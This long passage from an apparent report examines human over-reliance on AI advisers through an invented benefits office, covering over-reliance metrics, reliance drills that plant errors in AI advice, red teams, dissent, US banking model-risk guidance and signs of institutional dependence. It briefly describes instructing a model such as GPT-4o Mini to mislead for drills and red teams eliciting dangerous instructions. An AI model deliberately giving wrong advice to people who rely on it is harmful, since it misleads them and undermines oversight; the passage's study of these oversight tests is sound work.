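Suppose that 40 of the invented office's 230 disagreements concern people who recently moved abroad, and that the reviewer's first judgement is right in 25 of them. In the other 190, the adviser is right 175 times. If reviewers cannot distinguish the cases any further, their best rule is to trust themselves on people who moved and the adviser on everyone else. This gives 960 correct decisions, or 96%, which is only one percentage point better than always following the adviser. If there were no group of claims in which reviewers were right more often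 than the adviser, their overrides could not improve the office's accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also object to grading each decision by how it turned out. A reviewer who accepts advice on a claim with no warning signs has made a sensible choice, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues would count it as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and the reviewer's first answer was right. Guo and colleagues' approach is fairer to individual reviewers, but it requires enough data to estimate how often the adviser is right on each kind of claim.

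Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an earlier experiment with questions from a law-school admissions test. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants relied on it too much, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong pieces of advice. Showing those participants where the AI makes mistakes would therefore probably have helped more than reminding them that it can be wrong.

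In an earlier hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by adding their judgements to its advice. An office could calculate this potential gain before it pays for human review. The method is less suitable for decisions such as setting a payment amount, where a reviewer might choose a figure between the adviser's and their own.

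### Measuring reliance without a first judgement

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that research should also cover settings where people see the AI's advice straight away, since people in real jobs often make no independent decision first. They also warn that people may stick to a first answer because they have already given it. That could be one reason why participants in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues so rarely switched.

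Without a first judgement, an office can still work out what its approval rate says about accuracy. If reviewers approve more advice than is correct, final accuracy must lie in the range

*AI accuracy ± (100% − approval rate)*

If the AI is 95% accurate and reviewers approve 98% of its recommendations, the invented office's final accuracy is between 93%, if all 20 overrides are wrong, and 97%, if they are all right. The office can't tell from the approval rate alone where it falls in this range. If it already knew the AI's accuracy, it could find out by establishing the right answer on only the 20 claims its reviewers overrode.

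Approval rates can also be too low for human review to help. An adviser that is 95% accurate makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 claims, so if reviewers override more than 100 of those claims, most of their overrides must be wrong.

Schoeffer and colleagues warn against judging a new safeguard by accuracy alone, because anything that makes people accept more advice will improve accuracy when the advice is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) seems to have found an example of this. Written explanations increased the share of advice that people handled correctly, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

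Researchers can also compare people who see the advice with similar people who don't. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method for experiments that did not record a first judgement. Suppose 60% of caseworkers who work alone disagree with the adviser about a claim, but only 15% of those who see its advice do. The advice has apparently changed the minds of 45 out of every 60 people who would have disagreed, which gives an acceptance rate of 75%.

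This method can estimate how a group responds to advice, but it can't identify which reviewers are over-relying on it. *Beyond AI advice* may also understate acceptance when it averages the results, because it records an acceptance rate of zero for cases where everyone in the unaided group already agrees with the AI and there is no disagreement for the advice to resolve.

Asking people how much they rely on AI is easier than tracking their decisions, but much less accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations. The ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation between participants in how often they did so.

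### Inconsistent definitions of over-reliance

The three competing views of over-reliance can produce very different figures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional view, ten used the one from Schemmer and colleagues, and two used the dominance view.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) gives the formulas for the dominance view, which compares the odds of wrongly giving in to the AI with the odds of rightly holding firm. A result above 1 means the AI's influence is harmful on claims the person first judged correctly. The table applies this calculation and three others to the same week in the invented office.

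| Measure of over-reliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all wrong advice that reviewers accepted (traditional view) | 40/50 | 80% |
| Share of right first answers that reviewers gave up after wrong advice (1 − relative self-reliance) | 30/40 | 75% |
| Right first answers given up, as a share of all first disagreements (formula in Raees and Papangelis) | 30/230 | 13% |
| Odds of wrongly giving in ÷ odds of rightly holding firm (dominance view) | (30/970) ÷ (10/990) | 3.1 |

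A supplier could truthfully report an over-reliance rate of 13% while a critic reported 80%. An office comparing its own reviewers with published results would also need the number of cases each percentage is based on.

The studies also don't closely resemble workplaces. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 used lay people or online crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI system. Most measured reliance in one-off interactions, and few tracked it over time. The formulas would work just as well on the same reviewers every month, but these studies provide little evidence of how reliance changes over a year of mostly good advice.

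### Unknown answers and rare mistakes

Every measure of over-reliance in the table requires knowing which decisions were right. If the invented office calculated relative self-reliance from appeals, it would measure only how reviewers handle wrongful refusals, and only among claimants who appeal.

It could instead ask experts to decide a random sample of claims again, but they would have to be much more accurate than the adviser, and such experts become harder to find as the adviser improves. If the experts also got 95% right, and their errors were independent of the adviser's, then in 1,000 claims they would correctly identify 47 or 48 of its 50 mistakes but wrongly mark about as many of its good recommendations as mistakes. Half of the apparent over-reliance would then come from the experts' own errors.

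First judgements also take a lot of time. If a careful one takes two hours, as it did before the office bought the adviser, a sample of 100 claims would take up half of the ten reviewers' working week. The reviewer would be right and the adviser wrong on only about four of those claims. If true relative self-reliance were 0.25, there would be a 32% chance that reviewers would switch to the adviser's wrong answer on all four, and the office would record a score of zero.

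Even a sample of 1,000 claims, which would take the whole office five weeks, would leave a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.40. If the adviser were 99% accurate, the office would need five times as many claims to find as many useful cases. Reliance drills would produce such cases much faster.

Asking for a first judgement may also change the behaviour the office wants to measure. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, in which some participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. These participants came closer to the ideal reliance level than those who saw the advice immediately, but they were slightly worse at telling which advice to accept. A test in which reviewers judge first could therefore make an office's over-reliance look less serious than it normally is.

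### Written advice and agents

The standard measures suit an adviser that recommends "approve" or "reject", but language models often produce several paragraphs of advice. Suppose the invented office's adviser writes a one-page assessment in which it gets a claimant's income right and misreads the tenancy agreement, but still correctly recommends approval. A reviewer might copy the income figure, correct the error about the tenancy and approve the claim. This would count as simple acceptance in the agreement rate, even though the reviewer caught a mistake.

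Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording which parts of an answer people accept, or measuring how much they edit the text before using it. Either measure would have detected the tenancy correction. But a reviewer may leave text unchanged because they checked it and found it accurate, so light editing doesn't prove over-reliance.

Conversation causes a different problem, because a reviewer who questions the adviser while still forming a view has no unaided first judgement to compare with the final one. The adviser's early answers may also influence how the reviewer thinks about the rest of the claim. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how people's views change from one turn to the next. This could show when the adviser had most influence, but not what the reviewer would have thought without the conversation.

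Some questions also have no single right answer. Two competent caseworkers might disagree about whether an illness was a good enough reason to file a claim late. For open-ended tasks like this, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest counting it as over-reliance when someone relies on the model and does not achieve what they wanted. This makes it possible to measure over-reliance without an answer key, but it also counts cases where the person was unlucky or would have failed without the model.

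Recording whether people doubt the advice and whether they check it would also help. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on false AI answers and found that nearly all studies measured reliance but few directly measured doubt or checking. A reviewer who accepts a false statement without suspicion needs different help from one who looks it up and misunderstands the source. The invented office could record whether reviewers opened the original documents before they approved a claim. Asking whether they were happy with the advice would be less useful. In an experiment on choosing cars, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, people found search with a language model more satisfying even when it led to less accurate decisions.

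AI agents that take many steps before reporting back are even harder to assess. An agent in the invented office might request documents, search databases, calculate income and draft the decision letter. If it took 30 steps and got each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would complete only 74% of claims without a mistake. A reviewer who approved the letter would be accepting all 30 steps. The office could ask for approval at every step, but the approval rate would then be as hard to interpret as the rate for Claude Code's permission prompts.

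Asking the reviewer to judge first does not fully solve this, because the agent has already chosen the evidence. If the agent never requested a medical report, it and the reviewer may both reach the same wrong decision, and the standard ratios would exclude the case because the two agreed. An independent first judgement would require somebody to gather the evidence again from the beginning, which is much of the work the office bought the agent to avoid.

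## Planted errors and red teams

An office can test its reviewers by planting mistakes in its AI adviser's recommendations instead of waiting for real ones. But a planted mistake tests only one reviewer at one moment, so an institution also needs a red team to look for weaknesses in the whole process of turning recommendations into decisions.

### How a reliance drill works

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly make some AI advice worse and see whether people follow it.

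Investigators first choose a mistake that is subtle enough for people to miss but serious enough to matter. If people can normally get a task completely right given enough time, a small error will do. If speed also matters, managers have to decide how inaccurate the advice must be before a slower human answer would be better. When nobody can set that threshold in advance, investigators can plant mistakes of varying severity and see which ones people miss. To plant a mistake, they can edit the advice by hand or instruct the model to mislead. When instructed to mislead, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini gave a wrong answer to a medical exam question that it usually answers correctly.

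The investigators then assess the risk. A surprise drill during normal work is the most realistic test, but an uncaught mistake could hurt someone. A separate training environment is safer, though people may behave differently there. Hunter and colleagues would never run live drills in settings like nuclear command. In a hospital, managers could time drills to avoid emergencies, or let some doctors suspend them.

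In the main example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand contains a small piece of false medical information, planted as a drill. A doctor who tries to send it fails the drill, but the system blocks the email. Investigators then check whether the drill did any harm and repair any they find. They debrief the doctors, partly so that nobody concludes that the AI is always wrong. Doctors who fail get a warning, and those who keep failing take a course on checking AI advice. If many people fail, the organisation might add safeguards or, in an extreme case, stop using the AI.

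During a drill, the hypothetical benefits office could hold its decision letters for a day so that it had time to correct any planted mistakes that reviewers had approved. If it planted 30 mistakes and reviewers missed six, leaving those six uncorrected would cost $60,000, at $10,000 per wrong decision. The office would also need to delete the false advice from claimants' files, because a later reviewer might mistake it for a real finding.

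Staff may reasonably object to an employer that tricks them. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make people anxious, and that some might start using unmonitored AI tools to avoid the drills. An employer could reduce the deception by telling staff that drills happen but not when. Reviewers would then probably check more carefully than they would without drills. That helps while the drills continue, but it means the employer can't tell from the results how carefully people would check if the drills stopped.

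### Trials since the proposal

Hunter and colleagues outlined a randomised trial of drills but did not run it. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would get AI advice, and a third would get the same advice with one or two planted mistakes, then feedback on how they handled the mistakes. Comparing the last two groups would show whether drills reduce over-reliance and whether they make people reject good advice. Nobody seems to have published such a trial since, with students or in a working institution.

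Laboratory researchers often give people wrong AI advice, and the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed did so in maze puzzles, law-school admissions questions and numerical estimates. But they mostly measured whether people accepted the advice, which doesn't show whether a drill makes people more careful afterwards. Claude Code testers in an Anthropic study missed most of the dangerous commands planted for them, but that study doesn't show whether a drill makes people more careful either.

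The closest evidence is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect, which the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They resolved 27.8% of these defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second.

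Participants may have improved because running into defects made them more careful, or because they had had more practice by the second round. Every participant encountered defects, so there was no comparison group to separate the two explanations. In earlier interviews for the same research, one regular AI user said that finding a made-up citation "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check more. Dissanayake and colleagues say it is unclear whether such renewed attention lasts.

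### Why people miss rare mistakes

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. In the original experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The effect also seems to matter outside the laboratory. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* puts the miss rate in breast cancer screening at 20% or 30%, and suggests that about half of those misses happen because cancer is rare among the people screened. It also argues that people have little voluntary control over the effect. That may be too pessimistic, since motivation helps, according to the title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence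 effect*.

People also tend to miss the kinds of target that appear least often. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They may also have been less familiar with the rarest items, which could explain part of the gap.

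If the same thing happens with AI advice, a better adviser could make its reviewers worse at catching the mistakes that remain. Suppose the invented office's adviser improved from 95% to 99.9% accuracy. The office would have one mistake a week instead of 50, and each reviewer would see one about every ten weeks. Even with the current adviser, reviewers might become good at spotting misread incomes, which they see every week, and still overlook a kind of mistake that occurs twice a year.

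### Whether planted errors make people more vigilant

Airports have planted fake threats for years. *Threat image projection* software inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. When the screener spots it, the software immediately shows a message that the threat was planted. Many countries require airports to use the software, mostly for training and monitoring staff. A screener whose monthly score drops below the standard has to retrain.

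Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among 12 shapes, most or all of which were Ls. Each student did 250 ordinary trials without feedback, and a T appeared in 10% of them. Each also did another 250 ordinary trials with 50 extra trials added, and got feedback on the extra ones. For some students, every extra trial contained a T, and the researchers scattered these trials among the ordinary ones. For the others, the extra trials came in a single batch, and half of them contained a T.

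Both arrangements helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. They reported a T that wasn't there less than 2.2% of the time, whether or not they had extra trials. With the extra trials, they also searched longer before deciding there was no T, averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

Later experiments suggested that the benefit is narrow. When people searched for two different letters, they improved mainly on the one that appeared more often in the planted trials. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's attention to similar-looking items but did not make them inspect more of the display. The benefit also seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from feedback alone. If the same is true of AI advice, warning a reviewer after a failed drill might help less than running drills often.

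Becker and colleagues' scattered trials tripled the number of target Ts, from 25 to 75. Managers in the invented office would have to plant 100 mistakes a week, or ten per reviewer, to triple the number there from 50 a week to 150. Planting at the rate in Hunter and colleagues' email example would add one a week, which would barely change how common mistakes seem. Occasional drills therefore mainly measure vigilance. Frequent drills might raise vigilance, but the office would then be measuring the raised level.

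*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes experiments in which a short period of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing, at least for a while, to report a target in later blocks where targets were rare. Researchers have also improved detection by falsely telling people that they had missed targets, but an employer who did this would be lying to staff about their work.

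People who become readier to report targets can over-correct and report ones that aren't there. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect. Only the bursts of frequent targets worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, so the side effect may depend on the task. If drills helped the invented office's reviewers catch ten more mistakes a week but also made them reject another 1% of the adviser's 950 correct recommendations, the net gain would be about half a claim a week. Drills should therefore include advice the office knows is right, and the office should count how often reviewers reject it.

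Spotting a T takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of benefit rules, so these experiments are only weak evidence about people who read case files. They do suggest that planted mistakes should resemble the real mistakes an office most wants to catch.

### Lessons from fake phishing emails

Hunter and colleagues compare reliance drills to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health through ten simulated campaigns over eight months. Employees assigned to receive training when they fell for a fake email had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than those who received none.

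Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that this kind of training did not make people more resistant to phishing and could even make them more susceptible. In both studies, the untrained employees also received fake emails, so the results are evidence against the usual training but don't show whether receiving fake emails makes people more alert.

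The failure rate depended heavily on the email. In the San Diego study, under 2% of recipients clicked on a link about updating their Outlook password, but over 30% clicked on one about the organisation's holiday policy. Similarly, an office could make its reviewers look excellent or hopeless by planting mistakes that are easy or hard to spot. A drop in the catch rate from one year to the next means little unless the mistakes were about equally hard to spot in both years.

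Lain and colleagues' findings about employees as a group were more encouraging: the company could effectively detect new phishing campaigns from staff reports, even though many individuals fell for them. A similar approach could work for repeated AI mistakes. If one reviewer in the invented office notices and reports that the adviser misreads a new tenancy form, the office can protect every later claimant who uses that form.

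### What a drill with 30 mistakes can show

Suppose the invented office plants 30 mistakes and its reviewers catch 24. The observed catch rate is 80%, but chance alone could easily have made it higher or lower. A common formula for a 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

*(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of planted mistakes and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 30, the interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The table compares this with smaller and larger drills.

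| Invented drill | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3 | 1 | 33% | 6% to 79% |
| Another reviewer | 3 | 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |
| Whole office | 30 | 24 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| Whole office, larger drill | 300 | 240 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

A drill with 30 planted mistakes can reveal a severe failure, such as reviewers catching almost nothing, but it can't track moderate changes. If the reviewers caught only 18 of 30 the next year, the fall from 80% to 60% would not be statistically significant. The formula also assumes that catches are independent. If a few reviewers approve everything unread, their misses will cluster, and the real uncertainty will be larger than the formula gives.

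The drill is even less suitable for ranking individuals. If ten reviewers split 30 mistakes evenly, each gets three. Suppose all ten are equally skilled and catch 80% of mistakes in the long run. On average, about five of them would still catch all three, four would catch two, and one would catch one or none. A manager who sent the lowest scorer on a course would be responding to bad luck. That reviewer would probably score higher in the next drill with or without the course, so the course would look effective even if it had no effect.

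The office would need about 60 planted mistakes per reviewer to have an 80% chance of telling apart a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes and one who catches 70%. That would take six weeks if the office planted 100 a week across all reviewers, but nearly 12 years if it planted one a week. Monthly individual scores are more practical for airport screeners, who check far more bags than reviewers check claims.

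A catch rate also needs a baseline. The caseworkers in the invented office got 80% of claims right before they had any AI, so they would have got about 24 of the 30 right on their own. Catching 24 is therefore what one would expect if the bad advice had no influence. Hunter and colleagues count people as over-reliant only if they would have done better alone, so by their definition this drill would show no over-reliance, even though one planted mistake in five got through. An office can measure the baseline by giving the same claims, without the advice, to another group of reviewers. If that group got 95% right, a catch rate of 80% would suggest that the advice was misleading people.

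### Red teams for the whole decision process

A *red team* is a group that an organisation asks to attack its own plans or defences. AI companies often use red teams to test a model, for example by trying to get it to give dangerous instructions. An institution that relies on AI advice also needs a red team for its own decisions, because good advice and competent reviewers can still produce bad decisions together.

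In airport security, fake threat images test the person watching the screen, while undercover officers carrying mock weapons test the whole checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that officers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons or explosives through in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, an alarm sounded, but the pat-down missed a fake explosive taped to the officer's back. A test that used only X-ray images could not have exposed that mistake. The officers probably knew the procedures better than most smugglers would, so the usual miss rate is likely lower than the 96% in these tests.

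One job for the invented office's red team would be to find claims that the adviser and the reviewers both get wrong. If their errors are independent, there are about ten of these a week. If both struggle with the same difficult claims, there could be as many as 50. A reliance drill won't find them, because it usually starts with good advice and makes it worse. The red team could submit fictional claims with known answers through the normal process.

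Some of these claims should leave out important information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 of the errors. Every system missed the same seven errors, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may also find it hard to notice missing information. A fictional claim without a crucial medical report would test whether the adviser or the reviewer asks for it.

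A red team can also argue against a recommendation before anyone acts on it. It couldn't do this for 1,000 claims a week, but it could for larger decisions, such as whether to install a new version of the adviser or stop checking simple renewals. Its members would need to see the underlying evidence, since otherwise they could only criticise the adviser's summary.

Finally, the team should test whether objections reach anyone who can act on them. In a test copy of the system, it could make the adviser recommend refusing half of the claimants who have recently moved abroad, and see what happens. A reviewer might override one refusal without reporting the pattern. A supervisor might forward a complaint to the supplier and wait a month for a reply. If 40 such people claimed each week and reviewers accepted the advice, each week of delay in the real office would lead to 20 wrongful refusals.

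Red teams can become routine, repeating the same tricks each year and writing reports that nobody reads. Drawing new cases from recent appeals would make the tests harder to predict. Managers should record how often the team's objections change a decision. If no decision changes in a year, the decisions may be very good or the managers may be ignoring the team. The team could find out which by planting a proposal with a serious flaw that only it and an outside auditor know about.

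### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Many organisations appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone whose job is to argue against a proposal whatever they believe. Schwenk (1990), in *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone. An institution with an AI adviser is in a similar position to the people in those experiments who had only the expert's recommendation.

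Real disagreement appears to work even better than devil's advocacy. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, everybody already favoured the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured whether the groups looked mainly for information that supported their preferred option. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did, apparently in part because it made the groups less confident.

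*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view was unknown, one who disagreed with the assigned position and one who agreed with it. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the three. Perhaps people take an objection less seriously when they know the speaker was assigned to make it, even if the speaker also believes it.

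These experiments did not involve AI. The two that compared sincere and assigned dissent measured how people thought and searched for information, and improvements in these may not lead to more accurate decisions. Still, the experiments suggest that an office should choose critics who already disagree with a recommendation, and protect them when they say so. But dependence makes such people scarce, because reviewers who no longer form their own view of a claim have no basis for disagreeing with a recommendation about it.

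### Effective challenge in US banking

In 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* described this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need an incentive to object, which is stronger if they are separate from the model's developers. They also need technical competence and enough influence to make sure that somebody acts.

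The 2011 guidance warned against leaving this to the people who use a model. They tend to focus on whatever affects their own results and are less likely to question an output that benefits them. Reviewers in the invented office might complain about recommendations that lead to angry phone calls and stay quiet about those that save them work.

In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still includes effective challenge by people with the expertise to criticise a model, the independence to stay objective and the standing in the organisation to bring about change. But it puts less emphasis on where these people work, and says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the structure of the bank's risk management function.

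The new guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a legal violation or an unsafe practice. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a traditional statistical model that scores loan applicants but not a language model that writes the recommendation.

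That exclusion came as bank leaders were beginning to worry about staff who overlook the mistakes of models that are usually right, as Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem*. An opinion article in American Banker predicted that examiners would still ask banks how they provide effective challenge for generative AI. The OCC (2026) said in an April bulletin that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of such systems.

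The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners assess how banks use AI. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC says the framework applies mostly to generative and agentic systems, and one of its 16 components covers internal audit and independent challenge. The framework ties the strength of controls to the possible consequences of failure, so a simple agent that can make payments may need closer oversight than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents.

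This framework does not bind banks either. It creates no new regulatory expectations or enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But the summary describes "human-on-the-loop" oversight as active monitoring by people with both the authority and the practical ability to intervene, which is a demanding standard. A bank that took it seriously would have to test its staff as well as its models, because even a rigorous challenge to a credit model would not reveal whether loan officers approve whatever it recommends.

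## Signs that a whole institution has become dependent

A reliance drill measures how well reviewers currently catch mistakes. Whether the institution could manage without its AI adviser also depends on how many people can still do the work and how quickly others could join them. Managers can track this with a few indicators, some of which change long before others.

### Why output figures stay good

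Most institutions measure how many cases they handle, how fast and at what cost. *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* (Šucha, 2026), by a former head of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that AI sustains these figures, so they give no warning when people lose the ability to do the work. Cutting staff saves money in this year's budget, but a later manager has to deal with the lost capacity. Nobody's objectives include making sure the institution could still function without the system in five years.

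Šucha offers an argument but little data. The invented example of the benefits office shows how it could happen. If every reviewer forgot how to decide a claim and approved everything, the office would still get 95% of claims right, at $20 per claim.

Systems with similar accuracy can also differ in how much they rely on people. *READY or Not*, a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, compared two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability target. A company that looked only at accuracy could unknowingly switch to a system that needs about a third more human review.

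### Early signs

Review time can fall early because reviewers can speed up without anyone's permission. The indicator compares the time they spend on each recommendation with the time a real check takes. The invented office could get review times from its software logs and measure a real check by timing experienced caseworkers as they check claims against the original documents. As before, we assume a real check takes 24 minutes.

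The length of a review doesn't reliably show how careful it was. An experienced reviewer may need only five minutes for a simple renewal, and a long review time may just mean that somebody left the file open over lunch. Even time spent checking can achieve little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed silent defects in a coding agent's work because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault.

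The override rate is more informative alongside override accuracy, the share of overrides that were right. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) reports that research on organisations treats both as core indicators, but that many systems in use don't record the data needed to calculate them. If a reviewer approves a claim and a colleague corrects the payment the next day, the log may show only an approval. To measure override accuracy, the invented office could ask an expert to decide the overridden claims again without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's.

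A falling override rate may only mean that the adviser has improved, so the office should compare it with the adviser's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing. That rule suits the invented office, where each reviewer sees about five wrong recommendations a week. But if the adviser were 99.9% accurate, even a careful reviewer could go months without a reason to override it.

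A third early sign, which can't be seen in overrides, is that people propose a smaller share of the options. The invented office could track this share for larger decisions, such as which procedures to change, by recording who first proposed each option. The figure is easy to distort. Someone might present an AI's idea as their own, and an AI that lists 50 weak ideas would shrink people's share even if managers still chose a human proposal every time. Recording who proposed the chosen option would help with the problem of long AI lists.

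### Late signs

Unaided performance is the most direct evidence of lost skill, but measuring it takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the invented office gives its staff 200 old claims with known answers and no AI advice. If each claim takes two hours, the test takes 400 hours of work. Fifty caseworkers could finish it in a day, but ten reviewers would need a week. The test therefore disrupts the office more as the office becomes more dependent and has fewer staff. It would also measure accuracy only to within about six percentage points, and people may try harder in a test than on an ordinary day.

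An institution should count staff as able to do the task without AI only if they have recently passed a test without it, at an acceptable speed. Job titles can be misleading, because newer reviewers may never have decided a claim unaided.

The time needed to resume work depends on how much of the service must be restored. The office can estimate it from the number of capable staff, their speed and the time it takes to hire more, then test the estimate by switching the system off in exercises. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), many air traffic control organisations keep basic backup systems that do just enough to land every aircraft safely. The invented office's ten reviewers could likewise begin at once to handle the 200 most urgent claims each week, though restoring normal service would take years.

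Reliance on one supplier means both the share of work that would stop if that supplier failed and the time it would take to replace it. A list of contracts is a poor guide to either, because two products may use the same underlying model or data centre. The office would need to ask its suppliers what they depend on.

### Two years in the invented office

Suppose the invented office took two years to go from 50 caseworkers to ten reviewers, cutting 20 posts between months 6 and 12 and another 20 in the second year. The recovery times assume that the office needs six months to hire and train enough people to reach 60 caseworkers, who then clear the backlog.

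| Invented office | Start | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Decision that a worse figure should trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims decided per week | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | None, because it does not move |
| Cost per claim | $100 | $100 | $60 | $20 | None, because it improves |
| Final decisions that are right | 97.0% | 96.2% | 95.6% | 95.0% | Compare with the adviser's accuracy alone |
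| Median review time (a real check takes 24 minutes) | 90 min | 40 min | 20 min | 10 min | Run a reliance drill before cutting posts |
| Options that people put forward | 100% | 80% | 60% | 30% | Ask staff for proposals before asking the AI |
| Override rate (the adviser's error rate is 5%) | 4.0% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% | Have experts recheck a sample of approved claims |
| Overrides that are right | 75% | 69% | 62% | 50% | Retrain reviewers on the claims they misjudge |
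| Time to change supplier | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months | Recover past records and test another adviser |
| Staff who can decide claims alone | 50 | 50 | 30 | 10 | Stop cutting posts |
| Time to restore normal service without AI | Same day | Same day | 18 months | 30 months | Hire staff, or have senior managers accept the risk in writing |
| Unaided accuracy | 80% | 79% | 77% | 74% | Schedule regular work without the adviser |

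Review time is the first sign to change. By month 6 it has fallen by more than half, but nobody has left and the office could still switch the adviser off without delay, so this would be the easiest time to act. However, managers could easily see the drop as a reason to cut posts, because the fifty staff have two hours for each claim and typically use 40 minutes, which makes two-thirds of their time look spare.

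A drill could show which reading is right. If reviewers catch as many planted mistakes in 40 minutes as they used to catch in 90, they have become more efficient, but if they catch far fewer, they have stopped checking properly.

Overrides get worse more gradually. Reviewers make about ten bad overrides a week throughout, but their good ones fall from 30 a week to ten. By month 24, their overrides no longer improve on the adviser's accuracy overall.

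Unaided accuracy falls by six points over the two years, but the office tests only 200 claims each time, so it can't rule out chance. Managers who waited for clear proof of lost skill would act only after cutting 40 posts. The signs could appear in a different order elsewhere. An office that dismissed most of its staff on the day it bought an adviser would lose its ability to resume work before anyone's review time changed.

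Managers should agree on thresholds in advance and name the person who must act on each one. Without a threshold, a manager with a tight budget can always decide to wait another quarter. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) lists more than 100 practical measures for organisations, eight of them meant to limit over-reliance and loss of skill. One of the eight is to reassess patterns of reliance periodically, but none gives a figure at which an organisation should act.

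### When an indicator becomes a target

People judged by an indicator may improve the number without improving the work. Suppose that at month 24 the invented office tells each reviewer to override 5% of recommendations, to match the adviser's error rate. Reviewers currently override 20 claims a week, so they need another 30. If they pick the extra 30 at random from the claims they would have approved, only about one of those overrides will be correct.

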